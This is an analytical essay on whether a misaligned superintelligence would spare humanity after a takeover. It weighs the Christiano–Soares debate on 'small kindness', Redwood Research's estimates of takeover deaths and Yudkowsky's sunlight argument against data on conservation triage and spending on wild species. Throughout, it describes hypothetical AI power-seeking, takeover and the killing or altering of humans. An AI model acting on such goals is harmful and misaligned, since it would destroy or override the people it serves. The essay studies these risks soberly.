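# Conservation Triage as Evidence on Whether a Superintelligence Would Spare Humans

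## The hope that a superintelligence would keep humans as people keep wild species

Some people expect that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at virtually every mental task, would treat humans roughly as humans treat pandas or chimpanzees. It could wipe humans out, but it would protect some of them. That expectation rests partly on the claim that people look after weaker species even when they gain little by it. Decades of conservation decisions provide evidence about that claim. They include conservation triage, the practice of dividing a limited wildlife budget by expected results, so that some species get little or nothing.

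### Superintelligence, misalignment and takeover

Superintelligence is still hypothetical. The word usually means an intellect beyond human abilities, though AI companies define it in slightly different ways, as Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. In September 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", as two words, for everything that US law defines as artificial intelligence, including ordinary software that makes predictions or recommendations. Only the older, one-word sense matters for the survival of humans.

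The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. MIRI's *The Problem* suggests picturing a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. MIRI sees no reason for AI progress to stop near the human level. In the board game Go, for example, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest within a year.

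An AI is misaligned if its goals differ from those its makers intended. This can happen even to careful makers, because they don't write the goals in directly. They train a neural network, using an algorithm that adjusts it until its outputs score well. The score depends on what the system does, regardless of its goals. MIRI compares this with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped people leave descendants, and it produced a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was once a fair guide to good nutrition but now leads people to junk food. An AI could likewise learn goals that match its makers' wishes during training but diverge from them once it has more power and options.

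AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems, rather than humans, hold decisive power over the world. MIRI expects a misaligned superintelligence to seek that power almost whatever its goals are, because resources help with nearly any goal and humans might switch the system off or build a rival to it. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, uses a somewhat narrower definition that excludes power AIs acquire by trading with humans, as long as the AIs largely keep their side of the deals.

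Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected several: about 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% from Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field whose own figure is 10–20%, said that anyone who offers such a number is making a wild guess. The comparison with wild species is about what would happen to humans if misaligned AIs did take over.

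### Hostile, indifferent and mostly indifferent AI

A hostile AI would aim to kill people or do something equivalent to them. Redwood Research thinks this is unlikely but does not rule it out, because humans feature so heavily in an AI's training that it might develop strong and strange preferences about them. Redwood roughly guesses that, if an AI takes over, such motives add a 4% chance of human extinction.

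MIRI and Redwood Research disagree about much else, but both think an AI's complete indifference to human lives would be enough to kill everyone. An AI that built self-replicating machinery at an exponential rate would produce waste and heat, and as a side effect could make the Earth uninhabitable within months. MIRI compares people to the crabgrass on a construction site, which the builders neither hate nor think about. Being useful to the AI would not protect people for long. MIRI points out that once cars had replaced horses, people turned surplus horses into glue, and the survival of the rest depended on human sentiment.

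The hope concerns a third kind of AI, which cares about humans slightly and about other things vastly more. Redwood Research estimates that keeping humans physically alive would probably delay such an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under one billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so a very faint preference might be enough. This is a large part of why Redwood Research puts the chance of literal extinction after a takeover at only about 25%, though it still expects around half of all people to die. A faint preference would do little to protect people whose deaths made the takeover itself easier.

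A slight motive to spare humans might not do much for the survivors either. Redwood Research concedes that an AI with such a motive could boil the oceans and keep them in a shelter. The alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Nate Soares have had a long dispute over whether an AI would care even this much, and in a way that humans would welcome.

One of Redwood Research's own doubts is about human behaviour. It observes that people and their organisations almost never do a good job on priorities that are tiny, need few resources and are unrelated to the rest of their work, because even a small task takes somebody's attention. It thinks AIs in the middle of a huge industrial expansion might be better placed to do so. Still, if people routinely let species die out that they could have saved for very little money, there is less reason than it seems to infer that a superintelligence would spare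 humans because doing so would take almost no resources.

### The chimpanzee analogy

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has given the popular version of this hope. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that humans may come to hold less than 1% of all intelligence and that he could not imagine them in charge of AI after that. He planned to give xAI's model, Grok, the mission of understanding the universe, reasoning that a curious AI would want to see where humanity goes. Patel objected that humans are also trying to understand the universe but have not expanded chimpanzees' territory as a result. Musk replied that people have made protected zones for chimpanzees: "Even though humans could exterminate all chimpanzees ..."

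When Patel asked whether the chimpanzee's position was the best that humans could expect, Musk said that an AI with the right values would care about expanding human civilisation. He named the Culture novels of Iain Banks, in which people live comfortably alongside far superior machines, as the most likely picture of a good outcome. He argued that eliminating humanity would free enough material for only a trivial number of extra robots or solar cells, all much alike, and that the AI would lose the chance to watch a unique species develop. Patel objected that humans may be more interesting than rocks, but the AI could turn the same matter into something more interesting than humans. Musk answered that variety counts as well as quantity. That gives an AI a reason to keep some humans, but it does little to settle how many, or on what terms. Musk also said that these were probabilities, not certainties.

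Later in the year, in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), Musk returned to the comparison. He said that humans are unlikely to stay in control of a vastly more intelligent AI, just as it is hard to imagine chimpanzees in charge, but that a truthful and curious AI would probably foster humanity. When the interviewer reminded him of his old remark that humans would at best be pet Labradors, he answered that Labradors are pretty happy.

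In November 2018, Musk used the same animals as a warning. In the interview behind Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that when *Homo sapiens* became much smarter than the other primates, it pushed them into very small habitats, and that this is why so few mountain gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees remain. Both versions describe the facts fairly, since people took most of the chimpanzees' habitat but did not exterminate them. The analogy sounds comforting or alarming depending on which of these facts the speaker mentions, so it needs more detail before anyone can draw a conclusion from it.

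Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky reject the hope outright in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their main objection is that an AI will probably end up with strange desires of its own and no humanlike urge to preserve things. Conservation evidence can't settle that, because it depends on how AI training works. They also object that the human urge to preserve nature is "spotty at best", so even an AI that shared it might treat humans badly. People rally to the panda, they write, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog die out in obscurity, and many people would rather be rid of some species, such as the mosquitoes that carry malaria. The conservation record can support or weaken this second objection, since it is about how humans behave.

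Musk's example is also favourable because chimpanzees are large, famous and much like people. A fair test has to include species with none of those advantages.

### How conservationists ration money

Around one million species face extinction, according to a global assessment that Wilson, Morales and colleagues (2023) cite in *Prioritisation to prevent extinction*, a review of how conservationists choose what to save. The main causes are habitat destruction, overexploitation, pollution, environmental change, and invasive species and diseases.

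The standard record of extinction risk is the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which uses numerical rules to estimate the risk to each species it assesses. Species listed as Vulnerable, Endangered or Critically Endangered are classed as threatened. The list does not include every species, and it covers some groups more fully than others. A listing records how much danger a species is in, but not what would save it or how much that would cost. Some governments have set priorities by Red List status alone, but Wilson and colleagues argue that this skips the actual decision about what to do, where, and with how much money.

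Wilson and colleagues describe conservation funding to date as too small to meet the world's agreed targets. They call the size of the budget a "socio-political decision" because it depends on what governments and the public are willing to give. Campaigners try to raise more with flagship species, popular animals such as the koala, the tiger and the panda that attract donations. Critics worry that the money is then spent on those species rather than others.

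Given a budget, choosing among species becomes a problem with a definite form. Let $c_j$ be the cost of working at location $j$, and let $x_j$ equal 1 if the planner funds that work and 0 if not. With a total budget $b$, any plan must satisfy

$$\sum_j c_j x_j \le b,$$

and among the plans that do, the planner looks for the one that scores highest on some stated objective, usually the number of species saved. Take an invented case with a budget of $10 million. One critically endangered bird needs the whole sum. Five frogs need $2 million each, with the same odds of success. A planner who counts species funds the frogs, and the bird gets nothing, although nobody involved wished it any harm.

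The outcome depends heavily on the objective. The Alliance for Zero Extinction, launched in 2005, aims for no species to be lost, and it has identified more than 850 sites that are often a species' last refuge. Someone with that aim would treat the bird's fate as a reason to find another $10 million.

Choosing the frogs over the bird is triage. Conservationists borrowed the word from emergency medicine, where staff with too few resources may give up on a few critical patients who need a great deal of care so that they can treat a larger number of less critical ones. Conservation triage allocates limited money by expected result, so some species get little or nothing. Conservationists disagree about whether it amounts to deciding to let species die. Wilson and colleagues defend it as a way to compare what different levels of spending would achieve, which can also show how much more money it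 would take to save most species.

### Four questions for the conservation record

Anyone who wants to know what this record implies for humans under a superintelligence has four things to find out.

1. Does the stronger party spend anything on the weaker? The hope fails at once if the answer is no. If the answer is yes, the amount matters too. Redwood Research's argument needs an AI to give up less than a billionth of its resources. If people give up a larger share than that and still lose species they could have saved, then a willingness to spend a little is no guarantee of survival.

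2. Which of the weaker get the help? Wilson and colleagues report that research on threatened species leans towards those that are large, charismatic or economically valuable. Charisma, in this setting, means the traits that make people want to save an animal, such as size or a likeness to humans. If money follows charisma as well, then the fate of humans would turn on whether an AI happened to find them appealing, by standards that nobody can now predict.

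3. In what condition does the stronger party keep them? A species can survive in a reserve, in a cage, or in a form that its keepers have altered. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, imagines AIs that digitise human brains and leave them in a simulated world, or that hold humanity for ever to the values of the 2020s. In each case humans would have escaped extinction, and few people would call it a good outcome.

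4. What happens when protection becomes costly? Sparing a species that stands in nobody's way takes little commitment. The harder evidence comes from cases where a protected animal lives on top of something people want. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that nature may lose such contests only because human technology is limited, and that a richer civilisation could perhaps afford both. A superintelligence might be that rich in the end. During a takeover, and in the first months of its expansion, it would not be yet, and those are the months in which Redwood Research expects a great many of the deaths.

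## The dispute over whether a very small amount of kindness would save humanity

In 2023 Nate Soares published an essay on the web forum LessWrong arguing that an AI won't come to value other kinds of minds automatically. Paul Christiano accepted this, but in the comments he objected to an assumption he kept finding in Soares's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, that a misaligned superintelligence would care so little about people that it would use them for their atoms. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024) reprints most of the exchange that followed. The exchange concerns small kindness, meaning a willingness to spend a tiny share of one's resources on what existing weaker beings want. Christiano calls this "kindness", while Soares calls it "pseudokindness" because he thinks the ordinary word has too many other associations.

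### Christiano's argument from the human case

Christiano thinks people care, a little, about actual cows getting what the cows want. People may also like having cows in the landscape, but something cow-shaped might satisfy that taste better than a cow. People kill cows when doing so gets them something they value, but they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain.

He measures this kindness as a share of resources. He guesses that humanity would collectively spend much more than a millionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of whatever weak agents exist, with only a small part of that going to cows. He cites no figures, but spending on wildlife is one way to check his guess.

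Christiano then compares this with his opponents' view, as he understands it, that there is about a 90% chance an AI's share would be below one trillionth. Humans are the only smart minds anyone has observed, and he estimates their share at above one millionth. His opponents are therefore confident that AIs will be at least a million times less kind than the only known example. He concludes only that nobody is entitled to be nearly certain that AIs won't be kind at all, not that AIs will be as kind as people.

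Part of his reasoning is that human preferences are a jumble, and a jumble has many chances to include something kind. Suppose an AI's preferences come in $N$ pieces of equal weight, and each piece has a small chance $p$ of being kind, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is kind is

$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-pN}.$$

With a trillion pieces, each with a one in a hundred billion chance of being kind, $pN$ is 10 and the chance that at least one is kind is above 99.99%. One kind piece in a trillion is exactly the share in dispute. But these numbers are invented, and the result depends almost entirely on the pieces being independent. If either all of them are kind or none are, there is in effect one draw instead of a trillion, and the chance falls back to $p$.

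Christiano also thinks that neither evolution nor training would do much to remove such a small amount of kindness, because an animal or an AI that gives up a trillionth of what it has loses almost nothing. Whether this kindness appears at all therefore depends on what kinds of minds each process tends to produce, and he doesn't think anyone understands that well enough to be confident.

One objection is that humans may be asking about kindness only because they happen to have it, which would mean they chose the question to fit the answer. Christiano agrees that this would undermine some arguments, such as predicting that AIs will probably like art because humans do. But he argues that any species that builds a powerful AI will want to know whether the AI is going to kill it, whatever that species is like. He concedes that humans are still a sample of one, but says the question wasn't chosen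 to fit them.

Yudkowsky had explained human kindness as the product of many accidents. Early humans needed to trade favours, weren't clever enough to keep exact track of favours and kinship, used empathy to model one another, and had religion, among other things. As Christiano paraphrases him, aliens might have a 5% chance of turning out nice and AIs practically none. Christiano draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same list. When ten separate factors each push a trait up or down, they tend to average out, so species should differ less from one another than if a single rare accident were responsible. AIs also have their own factors. They learn by imitating humans, many of whom are kind, and their training rewards them for being kind or at least seeming so. Christiano could accept odds of 50% or somewhat lower, but he called a figure near zero "a joke".

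He found one counterargument compelling. Evolution shaped human motives while humans were still fairly unintelligent, and human intelligence then grew faster than evolution could adjust those motives. AI developers, by contrast, keep training a system as it gets smarter. If kindness makes an AI perform worse during that training for long enough, the kindness will disappear. Christiano doubts that kindness hurts performance in the situations AIs train on.

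Competition after training might also eliminate a small concern for humans. One commenter on the reprinted exchange expects AIs to build further AIs, with those best at seizing resources leaving the most successors. On this view, concern for humans would survive only if the early AIs had it and AIs learned to cooperate before many generations had passed. Another commenter replied that any AI that wants power in the long run can do whatever competition requires for now and be kind later. But that kindness would come too late to save humans if the oceans were already boiling by then.

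Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and said that takeover would be a serious and irreversible step even if it killed nobody. He explained later in the thread that the 50% includes AIs that care a bit but fail to coordinate, wars fought during the takeover, and AIs with preferences about humans that humans couldn't survive. He disagreed with people who put the figure near 100%, which he thought made them look unreasonable while adding little to their case.

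### Soares's replies

Soares conceded that if an AI cared enough to spend a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents "in precisely the right way", there would be a decent chance that people alive today would enjoy their future. But he doubted that an AI would do so in the right way.

"Satisfying someone's preferences" can mean granting whatever they ask for, but an AI that did this might grant wishes that ruin all but the most careful people. It can also mean giving people what their past behaviour suggests they want, what they say they want, or what they would want if they knew more and had reflected for longer. Philosophers and AI researchers call the last of these extrapolated preferences, and it is roughly what Soares thinks people ought to hope for. The right interpretation is unclear even for a baby, since an AI that wants to satisfy the baby's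 preferences might or might not let it grow up. A superintelligence could work out which answer humans would endorse on reflection, but Soares worries that it would have no particular reason to care about that answer more than the others.

He made a similar point in an earlier essay, *Niceness is unnatural*. He argued that human niceness is full of detail, and that a very different mind would fill in those details very differently, probably ending up far from anything people would recognise as nice.

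Soares also doubts that humans, Christiano's one example, are kind in the sense Christiano defined. He guesses that if humans met a young alien civilization, they would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than fulfil its desires or leave it alone to mature. People who help a weaker species tend to also want to improve it by their own standards. If that's right, Christiano has no example, because nobody has yet observed a mind that simply gives weaker beings what they want.

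His remaining reply is that an agent willing to spend a trillionth of its resources on something can still fail to do so if it could use the same resources for a similar thing it likes better. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but he wouldn't if the same $5 could instead satisfy them in a way that led the fish to become wiser and learn about friendship. Similarly, an AI that could spare humans with very few resources might still not do so if it slightly preferred another use of the same matter.

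Together, these replies leave room for many outcomes in which an AI changes people beyond recognition. In 2023, Soares guessed that people would mostly end up dead instead. He hadn't tried to work out how confident he was, and wasn't sure he would go above 90%.

### Whether a helper would ask first

Christiano thought this made decent help sound much rarer than it is. When ordinary people try to help someone and find that they hate the proposed help, they try something else. A few utilitarians, who aim at the greatest total welfare, might go ahead with a plan that its beneficiaries regarded as no better than murder. But most people would ask the beneficiaries, learn that they didn't want to die, and leave them alive.

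Soares replied that he was imagining creatures without very consistent preferences, who would endorse each step rather than object, yet end up somewhere they would have rejected at the outset. This could happen to a teenager with a foolish philosophy and the power to commit to it permanently, even if nobody meant harm. Humans could easily wreck aliens in the same way by giving them power before they had the wisdom to use it.

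Christiano said that this was a different question from the one he had asked. He had in mind humans meeting a weaker species that they had no reason to kill, that could talk to them clearly, and whose preferences were about as coherent as human ones. People who respect someone's preferences usually respect their independence too, and they can avoid killing everyone without calculating anybody's extrapolated preferences. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, suggested that the simplest version of small kindness is to give the weaker beings their own surroundings and some resources, and otherwise leave them alone. A well-run nature reserve does something close to this, although the animals can't tell us whether they want it.

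By the end, Soares had made a real concession about extinction, but hardly any about how good the survivors' lives would be. The argument had moved him somewhat towards the view that a misaligned AI would keep existing people around and warp them in some direction it preferred. He thought the argument plausibly supported this "to a threshold of at least 1 in 1000", but said he didn't know where he would end up. He still doubted that an AI would do right by people in the way they would want. He could believe that granting wishes within a budget was a goal simple enough to arise in many minds, but doing right by someone seemed to him much more particular to humans.

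Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had a different doubt. He thinks concern for the beings who happen to exist now might not survive much reflection, in humans or in AIs. A mind that thought hard about kindness might decide to be kind to all the minds that could exist, or to some idealised human that no living person resembles. He compared this to how people stopped caring about the gods in the sky because they came to think "gods" was not a good description of anything real, rather than because they had become harsher. Christiano answered that this was a prediction about humans, and that he didn't believe people would get rid of 99% of their kindness to existing beings if they had long enough to think. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, also found it implausible that most humans would on reflection choose to end human life and use the resources for something else.

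### Sunlight for Earth

Some people who want AI development to go faster argue that humanity could survive without any kindness from a superintelligence, because the solar system is so large that the superintelligence would have no use for Earth. Yudkowsky (2024) replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that sparing Earth would still mean giving up some of the Sun's energy.

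He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. To keep Earth alive, it has to leave a hole for the light that would have reached Earth. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of radius $R$, about 6,370 km, at a distance $d$ of about 149.6 million km. The Sun's light spreads over a sphere of that radius, so Earth's share is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2}=\left(\frac{R}{2d}\right)^2=\left(\frac{6.37\times10^{6}}{2.992\times10^{11}}\right)^2\approx 4.5\times10^{-10}.$$

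Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is about $77. Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it, and Yudkowsky sees no more reason to expect an AI to leave Earth its sunlight.

The hole also has to follow Earth around its orbit. An AI that left the whole ring open all year would give up about $4\times10^{-5}$ of the Sun's light, roughly a hundred thousand times as much as with a moving hole. The smaller loss therefore assumes that the AI keeps steering its collectors out of the way for as long as people are to survive on Earth.

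Yudkowsky thinks trade wouldn't help. Arnault would pay $77 for a biscuit only if he valued it at more than $77 and couldn't buy it for less elsewhere. Likewise, humans would have to use Earth's sunlight to make something the AI valued more than whatever it could make from the same light itself.

Yudkowsky is explicit that his point about Arnault is narrow. He isn't denying that Arnault has ever done any good, and Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive biscuit if he wanted to. Whether he spends the money depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and hardly on the size of his fortune. This defeats the claim that an AI would spare Earth merely because space is big. It doesn't refute Christiano's argument, which is about an AI that does want humans to survive, though only slightly. Yudkowsky rejects that argument separately, because he doesn't think today's methods can give an AI such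 a wish.

If an AI did want people alive, he adds, it wouldn't need a large solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. That is around five millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth and about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output, well under Christiano's trillionth, before counting the energy lost in growing food. Leaving a hole for Earth's sunlight would take far more, about 450 trillionths of the Sun's output. An AI with only one star couldn't leave that hole if it gave just a trillionth of its energy to kindness, but a millionth would be enough some 2,000 times over. For an AI with many stars, the same hole would take a far smaller share of its energy.

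### What delay would cost

Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on takeover deaths, thinks sparing people would set an AI back mainly by delaying it, which would probably matter more than the lost sunlight. The AI's industry would start on Earth, and an AI that has to keep the planet habitable, or even just build shelters first, can't expand at full speed. Because the universe is expanding, each delay also puts some distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Greenblatt estimates a delay of less than a month, which Christiano had also found roughly right in the 2023 thread, and thinks it very likely that the delay would be less than a year.

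For a patient AI with billions of years ahead of it, that is very little. Greenblatt thinks it could probably preserve the Earth's environment as well, using less than a billionth of its eventual resources, while keeping people only as digital copies of their brains might take about a trillionth. Christiano had similarly thought that at a trillionth it mattered whether people survived in their bodies or as stored copies, but he didn't think anyone had to die at a billionth.

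Greenblatt's argument fails if the AI is in such a hurry that it thinks a month's delay would lose it much more than a millionth of what it wants. It can also fail if several AIs are racing one another and can't agree to slow down, because any AI that stopped to protect humans might lose a substantial part of its position. He points out that impatient AIs would be more willing to make deals with humans and less likely to attempt a takeover at all, because much of what they stood to gain would have lost its value to them by the time they got it.

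A commenter on Redwood Research's notes raised the more basic objection that caring slightly about something doesn't mean devoting a small share of one's resources to it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than putting 1% of the fruit budget into apples. A billionth of the reachable universe might be a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, and an AI would have to prefer Earth's survival to anything else it could do with those stars.

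Both sides can be right, about different agents. Let $W$ be everything an AI will ever own and $f$ the fraction that it costs to spare humanity. One kind of AI attaches a fixed value $B$ to human survival, in the same units as its other goals, and spares people only if

$$B > fW.$$

As the AI gains resources, $W$ grows and $B$ doesn't, so a real but modest concern is eventually outweighed. An AI with another kind of concern sets aside a fixed fraction $k$ of its resources for the wishes of weaker beings. It spares people if $kW > fW$, or $k > f$, however much it has.

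Greenblatt means the kind of kindness that gives others a fixed share of one's resources. He thinks this kind is fairly natural, and that even people who lean utilitarian probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He accepts that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not spare humans, because they would be taking up some of that matter. His critic thinks that fixed shares describe people and committees well but are a poor description of AIs trained by trial and error. If conservation spending rises in step with wealth, that would suggest that people care in this way, but it couldn't establish how an AI would care.

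### Caring in the right way as a narrow target

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares restated their side on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They now emphasize what an AI would care about more than how much it would care. They argue that an AI behaving well 95% of the time doesn't mean it is 95% good or would give people 95% of the future. In their view, good behaviour has many possible causes, and most of them lead to bad outcomes once the AI has more options.

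They doubt that AIs pick up preferences from every concept they come across, which they suspect is a human quirk connected with peer pressure and tribal life. But they grant, for the sake of argument, that an AI might absorb millions or billions of preferences, including one for "free people getting what they want", and devote a billionth of the universe to it. They still think the hope this offers is probably an illusion, because the preferences aren't independent of one another. A wish to preserve humans would mix with the AI's other wishes, and the AI would probably want to edit the humans, much as even devoted conservationists might edit the cruellest parasites out of nature. Christiano's point about jumbled preferences relies on independence to make it likely that one of them is kind, but they deny that a kind preference would act separately from the rest.

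Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine several ways an AI might interpret people "getting what they want". One AI grants every wish without safeguards, so humanity ends the first time somebody wishes for it to end. Another fulfils people's spite and vengefulness along with their love. A third lets humanity grow and change, but steers the changes to suit its own odd tastes. A fourth decides that nearly all living things count equally as people, and builds a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations rather than forecasts, since they expect that no AI will get this far.

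They call caring about people in the right way "a small, narrow target", though they think developers who understood minds much better could in principle point an AI at whatever humans are trying to achieve, without having to list every human value. They consider this a pipe dream with current methods, especially if companies are racing.

A long list of bad ways to interpret kindness shows that they are possible, but not how likely they are. An AI that asked people whether they wanted a proposed change, and took no for an answer, would avoid several of these fates, as Christiano argued about ordinary helpers. It wouldn't avoid the ones in which people agree to each step and regret the result. Most of the examples also don't involve killing everyone straight away, so they support the claim that a slightly kind AI would be a bad guardian much better than the claim that it would wipe out humanity.

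### Estimates of deaths after a takeover

Greenblatt estimated in 2025 that AIs which had taken over would be about 85% likely to have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, either because they cared or because someone else would reward them for it. He gave about a 20% chance that some obstacle would prevent a slight motive from being enough. Together, these estimates make it roughly 70% likely that a slight motive exists and is enough to keep humans alive. He also saw perhaps a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, one for which the AIs would spend over a thousandth of their resources, and which would overcome most of the obstacles.

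After adjusting for this, he puts the chance that industrial expansion causes extinction at about 15%. Hostile motives add 4%, and the takeover itself adds about 5% in the cases where expansion doesn't kill everyone, for a total of about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects around 35% of people to die, which adds about 25 percentage points and brings expected deaths to around half of everyone alive.

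Greenblatt counts more outcomes as death than most people would. His figures include changing someone without informed consent in ways that person would find as bad as dying, and digitally copying someone who would reject it on reflection. So some of the futures in which Soares thinks an AI might "merely warp us" already count as deaths in Greenblatt's figures, and the two disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Soares replied to the notes that an AI's weak preferences about humans would probably get distorted, and that something other than existing people would probably satisfy them best.

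Another commenter, starting from the same notes, estimated that an AI takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation. He thought an AI would rarely kill only some people, because people facing boiling oceans would fight, and the AI would then either lose or remove the threat altogether. He compared this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

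Estimates like these assume that a takeover has happened, so they can't be compared directly with estimates of the overall danger. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). That figure already takes into account the chance that no takeover happens.

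In later comments, Greenblatt became somewhat more pessimistic. He raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of all people, or do something about as bad to them, from about 25% to perhaps 35%, but kept about 25% for an outcome that amounts to extinction. He also separated two motives he had earlier combined. He gives only about a 35% chance that AIs would themselves care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive, and he relies more heavily on the possibility that distant civilizations would compensate them for doing so. One critic put the chance that AIs would be nice enough of their own accord at no more than about 25%, and thought the true figure was much lower. A reader on Redwood Research's blog put the chance that training would leave an AI with a suitable preference at about 1%. The way people treat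 wild species is relevant to these estimates of whether AIs would care about humans, but hardly at all to whether others would compensate AIs for sparing them.

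## How much people spend on wild species, and which species get it

Conservation budgets are the closest test we have of Christiano's guess that humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on what weaker beings want. They don't fit his definition exactly, because money can preserve a species without giving any individual animal what it wants. Still, they show roughly how much people will give up for far weaker creatures.

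### The share of the world economy

Wiedenfeld, Alberts and colleagues (2021), in *Conservation resource allocation, small population resiliency, and the fallacy of conservation triage*, give the numbers for a first estimate. They cite about $21.5 billion a year for the world's major conservation programmes, and a world economy of about $82.5 trillion in 2018. That makes

$$\frac{21.5\times10^{9}}{82.5\times10^{12}}\approx 2.6\times10^{-4},$$

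or about 260 millionths. The spending figure is from roughly a decade before 2018, when the world economy was smaller, so the share at the time was probably somewhat higher. It is also more than half a million times the fraction of the Sun's light that an AI would have to give up to keep Earth lit.

Newer totals are larger, partly because they count more. *State of Finance for Nature 2026*, from the United Nations Environment Programme, puts the world's spending on "nature-based solutions" at $220 billion in 2023. *Biodiversity Finance Trends 2025*, from UNDP BIOFIN, a UN initiative that helps governments plan such spending, describes $58 trillion as more than half of global output. Global output is therefore under $116 trillion, and the $220 billion is at least about 1,900 millionths of it.

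But much of that money has little to do with wild animals. About $66 billion is public support for sustainable farming, forestry and fishing, and tens of billions more go to things like wastewater and pollution control. Governments spend $82.2 billion at home on protecting biodiversity and landscapes, which is at least 700 millionths.

The narrowest count includes only projects aimed at particular species or groups of species. *Limited and biased global conservation funding means most threatened species remain unsupported* (Guenard, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) covers about 14,600 such projects over 25 years. They received a total of $1.93 billion from 37 governments and non-governmental organisations, according to *Who Gets the Lion's Share?* (2025), the University of Hong Kong's press release for the study. That is about $77 million a year, roughly 0.3% of NASA's budget.

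| What the total includes | Dollars a year | Share of the world economy, in millionths |
|---|---|---|
| Projects for particular species (Guenard and colleagues) | 77 million | about 1 |
| Major conservation programmes (Wiedenfeld and colleagues) | 21.5 billion | about 260 |
| Governments' domestic spending on biodiversity and landscapes (UNEP) | 82.2 billion | at least 700 |
| All nature-based solutions (UNEP) | 220 billion | at least 1,900 |

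The first two rows use the 2018 world economy. The economy was smaller in most of the years that Guenard and colleagues studied, so the true share in the first row was a little higher. Their total is also a minimum, since it comes from a sample of funders.

Christiano's guess holds on three of the four counts, and the fourth is about equal to it. It is harder to tell how much of the money is spent out of kindness. UNEP defines nature-based solutions partly by their benefits to people, and it justifies them by saying that at least half of the world economy depends moderately or heavily on nature. Wiedenfeld and colleagues cite a valuation of China's 67 giant panda reserves at $2.6 billion to $6.9 billion a year, which is 10 to 27 times what the reserves cost to run. Even a government that didn't care about pandas would have good reason to keep reserves like those. An AI that didn't need people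 would have no such reason to keep them, so the larger totals overstate how strongly the human example suggests that an AI would spare us. Spending on a project for one rare frog species is harder to explain by self-interest, and projects of that kind are in the row with the smallest share.

It also matters whether people keep giving the same share as they get richer. The evidence is thin and mixed. UNEP found that government spending on biodiversity and landscapes grew by 11% between 2022 and 2023, much faster than the world economy normally grows. The Convention on Biological Diversity secretariat's *Summary, conclusions and key messages of the global review of collective progress* (2026) covers a longer period and draws on national reports from 129 governments. It found that domestic and international spending were generally rising, but that domestic spending had fallen as a share of national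 output. Private money peaked in 2021. On those figures, total spending is growing more slowly than the economy, so people don't seem to be giving the fixed share that Greenblatt thinks natural. But a few years of uneven government reporting can't settle the question.

### Why so much money fails to stop extinctions

Wiedenfeld and colleagues cite an estimate that conserving species adequately would cost $76.1 billion a year, or about 0.092% of the 2018 world economy. People were spending 0.026%, a little over a quarter of the amount needed. At that level of funding, they save some species and lose others.

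Estimates of the funding needed to protect nature have grown. *The world has spent 35 years funding biodiversity*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, reports that the world was spending about $52 billion a year in 2010, when experts thought it needed between $150 billion and $440 billion. UNEP now puts the need for nature-based solutions at $571 billion a year by 2030. The UK government's *Biodiversity Finance Trends Dashboard 2025* uses a figure of $700 billion a year for the shortfall. These figures cover different things, and part of the increase comes from wider goals, such as limiting climate change. But even $700 billion is only about 0.6% of world output, which people could afford but have so far chosen not to pay.

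Conservation spending also has to counter the effects of other human activity, including farms, mines, roads and towns that take land wild species need. UNEP estimates that $7.3 trillion went into activities harmful to nature in 2023, over 30 times as much as went into nature-based solutions. Of the $7.3 trillion, $2.4 trillion was public subsidy, mostly for fossil fuels, agriculture and water use, and $4.9 trillion was private finance for industries such as energy and utilities. UNEP counts activities that could harm nature as well as those that certainly do, so the total doesn't measure damage. It does explain how wildlife can decline while governments spend billions on protecting it, often while also funding the harmful activities.

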